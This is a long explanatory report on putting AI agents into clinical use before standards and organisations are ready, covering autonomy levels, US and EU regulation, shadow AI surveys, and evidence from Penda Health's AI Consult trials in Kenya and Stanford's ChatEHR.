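# Deploying AI agents in health care before clinical standards and organisations are ready

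## AI agents in health care, and why review falls behind

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out steps in other systems, such as writing to a patient's record or sending a message. Hospitals and clinics use agents to book appointments, draft consultation notes, prepare the paperwork insurers want before paying for treatment and, in some places, order tests or renew prescriptions. *AI agents in clinical practice* (2026), a survey of the evidence by Xu, Ko and Kvedar, found that most early deployments are administrative. But clinical uses are spreading quickly.

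Hospitals already have procedures for checking new software, but these were developed for programs that displayed information and left a person to act on it. That person could catch a mistake before acting. An agent may finish the task before anyone has a chance to check it.

### From a flag to an order

Suppose a patient takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The drug can damage the liver and bone marrow, so the clinic checks the patient's blood every three months, and the latest test is six weeks overdue. Risk-score software, which hospitals have used for years, would use the patient's data to calculate and display a number, such as the probability of liver injury. If a nurse asked, a chatbot would explain how often people on methotrexate need blood tests. An agent could do much more with access to the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians keep patients'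 charts and order care. It could search for every patient on the drug, find that the result is missing, check whether another laboratory had already done the test and draft the order. It could then leave the draft for a doctor to sign, or place the order and message the patient.

Researchers define agents in similar ways. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: works in several steps, with earlier results shaping later ones; uses outside tools or databases; keeps track of the task as it goes; or divides the work among several modules. The survey excludes static prediction and one-off question answering. This definition depends on how the whole system works, so the same language model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

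The definition is broad enough to include a system that only reads charts and writes summaries, so a hospital can learn little about a system's risk from the word "agent" alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency, and recommends basing permissions on how serious and how reversible the action is.

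### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on 24 November 2026, makes that difference explicit by proposing five autonomy levels, from A0 to A4. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the overdue blood test.

| Level | Name | What the software does about the overdue test |
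|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the date of the last test and the usual interval |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Flags the patient and recommends ordering the test |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Drafts the order and the message, and holds both until a clinician approves them |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Places the order and sends the message by itself, within limits that the clinic has set |
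| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the patient's monitoring over months, changing the interval and its own plan as results come in |

Two boundaries on the scale matter most. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare executable actions, which need only an approval to take effect. At A1 the doctor still has to write the order and normally looks at the patient's name, the test and the date while doing so. At A2 the order is already drafted, so a wrong test or a wrong patient goes through unless the doctor notices the mistake. Liu and Liu therefore require case-by-case authorisation here, which means a clinician must give explicit, informed approval of one specific action for one patient before it takes effect. A doctor who releases forty drafted orders with one click, without reading them, has hardly met that condition, whatever the product's documentation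 calls the step.

At A3, the software no longer needs the case-by-case approval required at A2. It takes delegated action within set limits. For example, someone at a clinic may agree beforehand that the agent can order routine methotrexate blood tests for adults with no recent abnormal results. The clinic then oversees the agent by setting its limits and monitoring the outcomes.

Liu and Liu assign levels to specific actions within a specific workflow, never to a whole product, so one agent can be at A3 for reminder messages and A1 for dose changes. They add an automation scope of practice, which records what the software may do and under which conditions, and an autonomy safety case, which is a structured argument that the software's authority is acceptably safe in that setting. They do not treat a higher level as better, and a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

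The scale is a very recent proposal. Liu and Liu applied it to documented systems and invented scenarios, which illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show that any delegated action is safe. They also call for independent studies of whether different assessors would give the same workflow the same level. Until those studies exist, the scale is best used as a vocabulary for describing workflows.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a similar division in draft language that Utah's AI policy office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, an assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision, a directive system acts before a provider's review under an approved written protocol, and an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful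 review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician assesses "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, which is close to Liu and Liu's case-by-case authorisation. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office has asked for comments.

### What the existing standards cover

A clinical standard is a rule or accepted norm for safe care, set by a regulator, professional body, accreditor or hospital. Several kinds of standard apply to the methotrexate agent at once, and each leaves out different things.

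- Device regulation deals with the product. A regulator asks whether the software is safe and effective for the use its manufacturer intends. It does not ask whether a given clinic has enough nurses to deal with the results, and much hospital software falls outside the legal definition of a device altogether.
- Professional guidance deals with the clinician. Medical associations advise their members on how to use a tool responsibly; the American Medical Association (AMA), for one, issued a governance framework for agents in October 2026, as Gleeson (2026) reported in *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*. Such guidance tests no product, and it binds a doctor only so far as employers, licensing boards or courts take it up.
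- Accreditation deals with the organisation. Accreditors such as the Joint Commission in the United States, which has also turned to certifying hospitals' use of AI, look at whether a hospital has sound procedures and follows them. They visit at intervals and do not clear individual agents for use.
- Clinical safety standards deal with hazards in health software. They make somebody list what could go wrong, decide on controls and keep the record up to date. England imposes one such standard on manufacturers and another on the organisations that deploy their products. Of all these kinds, this one comes nearest to covering an agent in its actual setting, provided that the hazard record keeps pace with the software.
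- Scope-of-practice law deals with who may diagnose, prescribe or order. Legislators wrote it for licensed people. An agent holds no licence, so an order that it places has to rest on some clinician's authority or on a standing protocol, and the statutes seldom spell out how. California has dealt with one corner of the problem: its AB 489, in effect since January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence, as Digital Health Insights notes.

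A hospital could satisfy all of these and still have no rule for how closely to supervise an agent at A3. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks leave unclear how supervision should change as software gains autonomy, how much checking is enough to be meaningful, and who is accountable for harm that an AI-supported action contributed to.

### The FDA's present position

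In the United States, device regulation applies to software only if it counts as a device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it currently interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance it issued on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version.

Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition of a medical device. It must not process medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And it must let that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *Automation Bias and Clinical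 Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the first criterion in detail. According to CITI Program, a training provider, the FDA takes the third to mean that the software informs a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. Guideline-based order sets and alerts about drug interactions typically fit.

The January guidance loosened that third criterion. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate". The agency does not define that phrase, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) points out. The day after issuing the January guidance, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, which JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes as part of a wider shift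 in the agency's approach.

The FDA may have jurisdiction over some of the methotrexate agent's actions but not others. A recommendation to order the overdue test could well fall within the exemption. Software that places the order itself is harder to fit within it, because no professional receives a recommendation to consider. Messages to the patient raise a separate question, since the exemption covers support for professionals, and the FDA's existing digital health policies apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. Booking the appointment is administrative work, which Congress exempted elsewhere in the same Act.

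The agency has begun to consider the harder cases. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The proposal would classify devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports this structure in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), and notes that such devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The agency has received more than 500 comments, which give conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the society of regulatory affairs professionals. The discussion paper is not binding, so the January guidance remains the document in use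 for decision support.

### The EU AI Act and the hospital as deployer

European law places duties on the hospital as well as on the manufacturer. Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must also monitor the system in operation, suspend it and tell the provider if it appears to present a risk, report serious incidents, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and inform their workers before using it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. AMIA, the American informatics association, cites Article 14 in its proposed policies on keeping humans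 in the loop.

These duties depend on how the Act classifies the software. Software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment before sale, or if it is used for certain purposes the Act lists, such as triaging emergency patients. An agent that only books appointments will often fall outside both groups.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has required deployers to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and to soften the literacy duty. A hospital that plans by the original dates is therefore taking a risk.

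### Readiness and the management of change

Organisational readiness means that an organisation has the staff, skills, procedures, data and technical controls to use a tool safely. Much of this lies outside the software. If the methotrexate agent orders several hundred overdue tests in a week, the clinic needs people to draw the blood, laboratory capacity, and someone assigned to read abnormal results the same day. The medication list must also be accurate, or the agent will order tests for patients who stopped the drug a year ago.

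Change management means preparing people, roles and workflows for a new tool in a planned way, and supporting them until its use is routine. It takes longer than installation, and organisations tend to underestimate it. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) borrows the phrase "translation debt" for the hidden work that appears when an organisation adds AI to its existing workflows. Executives believe they have automated a task, but the work has moved into coordination, exceptions, reconciliation and oversight. McHugh and Higley are consultants who advise on such projects, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but it is consistent with research on older tools. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) draws on multi-hospital studies and systematic reviews, and concludes that adding AI to decision support without changing workflows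 and decision authority can raise clinicians' mental and administrative workload.

Part of that load is checking software output. When software flags a patient as high-risk, a clinician often has to open the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record agreement or disagreement, even when the clinical picture was already clear. An agent at A2 creates the same kind of work with every order it drafts. If nobody sets aside time for this work, clinicians will probably fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

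### The ordinary review cycle

Hospitals differ in the details, but a new tool usually goes through five stages. A department requests it, naming the product and the problem it should solve. Specialists then assess the product. Information security staff look at access and data flows, privacy officers at the use of patient information, clinicians at the evidence, and lawyers at the contract. Next, the hospital pilots the tool in one or two units, with measurements agreed beforehand. A committee then approves the tool for wider use, rejects it or asks for changes. The hospital reviews approved tools periodically, commonly once a year or when the contract comes up for renewal.

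The cycle suits a product that does one thing and changes slowly. It relies on the version in the pilot resembling the version in use eleven months later, and on users noticing when the tool goes wrong. Agents make these conditions harder to meet in three ways.

The most obvious reason review falls behind is the number of actions agents take. If an agent drafts 600 orders in a morning and a clinician spends one minute on each, checking them takes ten hours. A clinic can hire more reviewers, check a sample, or let people approve orders faster than they can read them. Mistakes also spread further than they do with a risk score. Xu, Ko and Kvedar write that a single model may produce one flawed output, but an agent can pass an error from one step to the next so that it compounds before a human intervenes. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a handbook chapter for leaders of academic medical centres,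 describes the resulting failures as faster and harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of an AI recommendation.

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes concentrating human judgement on the consequential points of a patient's care, because reviewing every small action may be impractical. If conditions change materially, or the time left to correct a mistake runs short, the agent's permissions would narrow automatically until a person renews them. This approach is sensible but demanding for a hospital, which must know in advance which points are consequential and have technical controls that can withdraw a permission mid-task.

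Updates are a less obvious problem. Developers of the underlying AI models release new versions every few months, and vendors adjust instructions and connections in between. By the time of a yearly review, the system the committee approved may no longer exist in that form. A system's behaviour can also change without an update, because patients change. Xu, Ko and Kvedar cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score built into a widely used EHR, whose alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. The model only raised alerts, but an agent with the same fault and the power to order tests would have ordered them.

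Agents also spread to new uses. An agent that can read charts, write orders and send messages for methotrexate patients can technically do the same for patients on lithium, and someone will soon suggest it. Each extension looks too small to need a new request, but on Liu and Liu's scale it is a new action in a new workflow and needs its own level. Access rights make this spread easier. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, observes that hospitals tie permissions to accounts and roles designed for people, who click one thing at a time and can explain what they meant. Brinsa argues that permission to read a record should not let an agent amend it just because the same application offers both functions.

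### How far adoption has gone

Three-quarters of US health systems report at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier, according to *Clinical Domain*, another chapter of the handbook for academic medical centres. Figures for agents vary much more. McHugh and Higley cite a December 2025 Microsoft study in which 3% of health system leaders were actively deploying agents and about 75% were piloting or exploring them.

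A survey published on 15 September 2026 gives a much higher figure. It comes from Imprivata, which sells access-control products, including one for registering AI agents and limiting their access, and so stands to gain if hospitals worry about unapproved agents. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that 28% said their organisation already had agents in production, 44% were running pilots or proofs of concept, and another 21% expected to deploy agents within a year. Respondents estimated that agents played a part in about a third of clinical workflows.

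Some of the gap between 3% and 28% may be real growth over those months. A good part of the rest probably comes from differences in who answered and in what each survey counted as an agent, since the term can cover both a scheduling assistant and a system that places orders.

In the survey's most quoted finding, 72% of respondents reported that AI tools or agents were deployed without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) includes that qualifier, but *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) omits it. The finding means that most of these organisations sometimes skip their own approval process. The figure is not the share of deployments that are unapproved, and the unapproved tools may not all be agents. Brinsa found no response rate, recruitment method, weighting or questionnaire in the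 report's account of its methods, so 72% is best treated as a rough indication.

Other evidence does suggest that unapproved use, in which staff use AI tools their organisation has not reviewed or authorised, is widespread. In a January 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), also a vendor, 40% of health professionals and administrators had come across an unauthorised AI tool in their organisation and nearly 20% had used one. Health systems also face competitive pressure to adopt AI. In a survey of more than 60 health system technology leaders, summarised in Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *New CIO Report* (2026), 94% said that delays in deploying AI would put their organisation at a competitive disadvantage. Only 4% of health systems had scaled AI with measurable outcomes.

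The evidence on the products themselves is thin. Xu, Ko and Kvedar listed 29 agents, including some built for research and teaching, and graded the evidence for each from E0, no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, a randomised trial or similar study with outcomes that matter to patients. Twenty were at E0 and nine at E1, which covers early observation, simulation and bench tests. None had reached E2, a prospective study of effects in a clinical workflow. A hospital committee that asks for such a study will usually have to run one itself during its pilot.

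In the Imprivata survey, 86% of leaders still felt able to control and govern what agents do, but only 17% thought their existing identity and access management systems would suffice without adaptation. Agents in clinical workflows ran under a clinician's delegated identity in 35% of the organisations, and another 46% used a mix of delegated identities and separate service accounts. If the methotrexate agent places an order under a doctor's identity, the order will look like the doctor's own unless the logs show that an agent placed it.

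## Penda Health in Kenya, before and after an active rollout

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, which together handle more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda gave about half of these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the record during a visit and point out possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

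AI Consult runs by itself in the background, but it only gives advice and doesn't order tests, prescribe or send messages, so it belongs at A1 on Liu and Liu's scale. Penda's experience therefore can't show whether it is safe to delegate actions to AI, but it does provide evidence about change management. That evidence is still useful for judging agents, because Penda switched the tool on a month before it began a serious effort to get people to use it. OpenAI, which partnered with Penda on the study, argues that getting people to use the tools is now the main obstacle in health care, since models can already do far more than clinics use them for.

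### The version that waited for a click

Penda was better prepared than most clinics. It had used electronic records since 2017, and in 2019–2020 it added rule-based reminders for common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, while Penda was also doing other work to improve quality.

The first version of AI Consult arrived in February 2024. To use it, a clinician had to click a button, choose a type of feedback and read the answer. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) followed its use through system logs and interviews in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, and clinicians said that repeated training and support from colleagues helped them overcome their early scepticism. But many skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is wrong but confident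 has no reason to ask for a second opinion, so Obong’o and colleagues advised developers to look for alternatives to giving advice only on request.

Even when clinicians asked for advice, they often did not use it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested the tool's longest form of feedback. In 62% of these visits, the clinician did not change the notes afterwards. The panel judged 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and 67 of those affected the final notes. By the study's count, clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed, and many of the cases rated most serious turned out to be judgement calls.

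Penda's own audit of 100 random cases had found no unsafe output. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain several, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. A hospital that audits its own tool should expect reviewers to differ in the same way, and should agree on what counts as harmful before it starts.

### What happens during a visit

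Penda introduced the second version in January 2025. In this version, the clinician no longer has to ask. The record has five critical fields: chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis and medications. Each time the clinician finishes one of them and moves on, the software sends everything documented so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

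- Green means no concerns. A checkmark appears and the clinician carries on.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell icon rings, and the clinician can open the advice or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appears, which the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing.

A clinician can acknowledge a red alert without following it, by closing the pop-up and leaving the plan unchanged. Changing the plan triggers a new check, and the colour usually drops to yellow or green if the change dealt with the problem. In one example from the paper, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription.

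### Fitting the tool to the clinics

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first considered running a check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Checking at each field could create a loop, because acknowledging one red alert triggered another check of the half-written note, which could produce another red alert. Penda's testers caught this loop before launch, and the engineers removed it. The engineers also added the green checkmark because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was coming.

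Penda then had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. It included missing vital signs, because a diagnosis made without them is unreliable. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were often reasonable, but clinicians would have had to drastically change how they wrote notes to satisfy them all, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold.

To adapt the tool to Kenya, Penda added local information to the instructions the model receives with each visit: common diseases in the area, a summary of Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own protocols and examples of red, yellow and green responses. Clinicians had told Obong’o and colleagues that the first version recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians still reported problems in a survey at the end of the 2025 study. One asked for Kenyan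 guidelines on meningitis and heart attack, and another complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to vomiting patients who couldn't keep tablets down.

### How Penda and OpenAI measured it

Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the tool. After some clinicians left, 57 worked with it and 49 without. For the second group, the software ran in what Penda calls shadow mode, checking every visit and logging its alerts without showing them to anyone in the consulting room. Penda could then count the alerts those clinicians would have received and left unresolved. Any hospital could run a tool in shadow mode before launching it.

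The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and compared 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know that the study was about a tool or which clinicians had it. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

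The table below shows the relative reduction in error rate among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the error rate was higher with the tool. The last column gives the number of visits per error avoided after the active rollout began.

| Type of error | Induction period (to 28 February) | Active deployment (from 1 March) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
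| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

The reductions from March onwards are substantial, and those for history, diagnosis and treatment held up when the analysis allowed for differences between individual clinicians. The result for investigations is weaker. The raters were strict. A relative reduction of 12.7%, with one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits, implies that they found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and about half of visits with it. Agreement between two physicians on whether a visit contained any error was only "fair" by the usual statistical standard.

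A bigger limitation is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers would look worse than one who was prompted to record them. Some of the drop in errors, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better notes rather than better care. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

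Patients reported no clear difference. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients have no answer on record. Patients' answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment if a physician rater thought their medication was inappropriate (7.9%) than if it was appropriate (12.3%). Clinicians with the tool also took longer, spending a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit compared with 13.0 for their colleagues.

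### What Penda added in March

Clinicians had training at the start of February, but there was no organised push to use the tool that month. Penda's clinical leaders tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits where the final check in any category was still red. At the beginning it was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and decided it had to change how people worked.

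The active rollout began with support from colleagues. Each clinic got a peer champion, a strong performer who showed others how to use the tool and coached them weekly. Branch managers explained why the tool mattered and where it fell short. In regular teaching sessions, clinical leaders went through real visits in which someone had acted on a red alert and the patient received better care as a result.

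Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by where they stood. The incentives were social, with Penda's quality leaders recognising clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The coaching revealed that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, so the alert came too late to matter. Encouragement alone would not have solved this, so Penda coached them to document during the visit and wait for the tool's response before taking the next step. For some, this was a major change in how they worked.

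The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and did not fall without it. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, however, the rate moved back towards its earlier level near the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

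The left-in-red rate was a good choice for a manager who needs one number, because it reflects what clinicians did about the advice, which a count of clicks would miss. It also has some relation to quality. Physician raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended in red, 54% where it ended in yellow and 34% where it ended in green. For investigations, the final colour had no clear relation to errors. Clinicians can also sometimes clear an alert by writing a fuller note, because the same model raises the alert and determines when it is resolved.

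Some red alerts are wrong, so the right rate is above zero, but ranking staff on this rate also gives them a reason to follow the wrong alerts. That would add to automation bias, which is a danger even without rankings. An organisation that copies Penda's method should also check how often clinicians accept advice they should have rejected.

### Was it the rollout?

Korom and colleagues conclude that active deployment was a key factor in the tool's success. The study's design supports part of that claim.

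From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made fewer documented errors than colleagues in the same clinics during the same weeks. Because Penda assigned the tool at random, a change in the season or the mix of patients should have affected both groups equally. The left-in-red rate also stayed flat in the comparison group, which makes a general improvement at Penda less likely. The tool and the rollout together therefore probably reduced documented errors.

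It is much harder to say how much of that was due to the champions, feedback and recognition, because Penda gave them to every clinician who had the tool, all in the same period. Other things had changed by then too:

- The software became faster. When Penda's staff sat in on visits in February, they found that the tool was often too slow to be useful, because so many requests were reaching the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code, and responses then took under three seconds on average.
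- The advice improved. Penda revised the instructions and thresholds in response to complaints. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and to 4–7% later.
- The alerts became easier to see. Early in February, red alerts did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens.
- Clinicians had a month of practice behind them.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit early in the induction period. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing, but Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements, so no one can tell whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues judged that heeding the alerts could have prevented or reduced the harm. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which alerts hidden from the clinician had recommended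 a closer examination. A review of all 12 of the study's safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. Hospitals should confirm that alerts reach the screen before asking why staff ignore them.

The difference between the two periods is also statistically uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap for every type of error, and for investigations the benefit was slightly smaller after the rollout began. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time for history-taking, 7% for treatment and 18% for diagnosis. These figures are probably too low, because the calculation ignores that each clinician accounts for many visits.

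The halving of the left-in-red rate is the best evidence that the rollout mattered, and weekly coaching and personal feedback probably had some effect. But faster software and visible alerts would have lowered the rate too. Penda could have separated these effects by finishing the repairs first, then introducing champions and feedback at randomly chosen clinics, and at the rest a few weeks later. Hospital groups that already plan to launch in stages could run that experiment at little extra cost.

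### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after the first study ended, a largely different research team began a trial of the same version of AI Consult in all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice while the tool was in development, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

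This time the main question was whether patients did better. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and experienced family physicians decided which of them had a treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues defined treatment failure as coming back with the same symptoms unresolved, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

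Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, most likely because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 23% of the patients in the AI group and under 9% of those in the other group. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. A benefit that large looks unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible.

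The trial did confirm the earlier finding about the quality of documented care. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes as appropriate when the clinician had the tool, with odds around 70% higher for each. Visits with the tool no longer took longer, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups. But antibiotic prescribing for fever and the management of high blood pressure did not measurably improve, although better decisions should have shown up in both.

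Better decisions may also take longer than two weeks to benefit patients. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Nairobi clinical officer credited the tool with helping to catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A child sent home with an unnoticed heart murmur could easily seem well on day 14. This is a single account from a satisfied user, but it shows how a short trial could miss a real benefit.

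The University of Birmingham's statement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes the tool as safe. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The panel rated the advice in 42 of the 1,000 red alerts it examined as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

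The trial did not repeat Penda's test of active deployment. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to promote use, because they wanted to see how the tool performed in routine care. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the red alerts that the panel examined, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel thought that the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial cannot show whether the lack of champions and feedback contributed to the disappointing patient outcomes, because no group had them. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult earlier and kept the habits they learned from it, which would make the tool look less effective than it is.

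Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. The four cents does not include the champions, the coaching or the engineers, which took most of Penda's effort.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. During the trial, an independent board reviewed safety data and could recommend pausing or ending the study. In routine use, Penda's own quality team reviews reports of harm and decides what to change.

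## Stanford's ChatEHR, with training before access and monitoring in use

Stanford Health Care in California did more preparation before launch than Penda Health, which had its tool running before it made a serious effort to change how clinicians worked. Stanford's software, ChatEHR, lets staff ask questions about a patient's chart through a large language model, and Stanford required training before giving them access. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), who built and run the system, describe its development and first months of use in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*.

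ChatEHR takes no clinical action. Its chat answers questions about the record (A0 on Liu and Liu's scale), and its automations flag patients for staff to consider (A1). The case is therefore most useful as evidence about preparing staff and monitoring a tool after release.

### From SecureGPT to a tool inside the chart

When ChatGPT came out, Stanford's leaders did not know how staff would use it or whether patient information would end up in it. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, said at a webinar that they built a secure place for staff to experiment and used what they observed there to decide what to build next (Healthcare Innovation, *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models*, 2026).

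On 29 January 2024, Stanford launched SecureGPT, a web application where staff can use patient information with a choice of language models. It probably reduced unapproved use of language models, since people with a safe tool have less reason to paste charts into a public one.

But SecureGPT had no connection to the EHR. A doctor who wanted a summary had to open the chart, find the relevant notes, copy them, switch windows and paste them in. This was tolerable for a single letter but impractical for a patient with years of notes, test results and scans. The largest records run to about 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The summary also couldn't include anything from notes the doctor hadn't copied. Doctors still had to find the relevant parts of the chart themselves, which is much of the work that a summary should save.

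ChatEHR removes the copying. A user opens a tab in the EHR, chooses which time range and types of data to include, and asks a question. The software collects the record and passes it to a model, splitting long records into pieces that it processes in parallel. The chat uses the clinician's existing EHR credentials, and every request to a model goes through a single gateway that logs it, according to the engineers' account, Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). Stanford later used those logs for monitoring.

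### Three pilots

Stanford ran two small pilots between February and October 2024. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, the software summarised the histories of 29 patients before they saw one of three physicians. About two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other pilot, the software drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, and six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and possible harm. One in eight was usable.

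These pilots were too small to give reliable error rates, but they showed that the nursing drafts were not ready. Shah and colleagues concluded that each task needed its own way of retrieving data, that clinicians had to help refine the instructions, and that the output had to appear where staff already worked.

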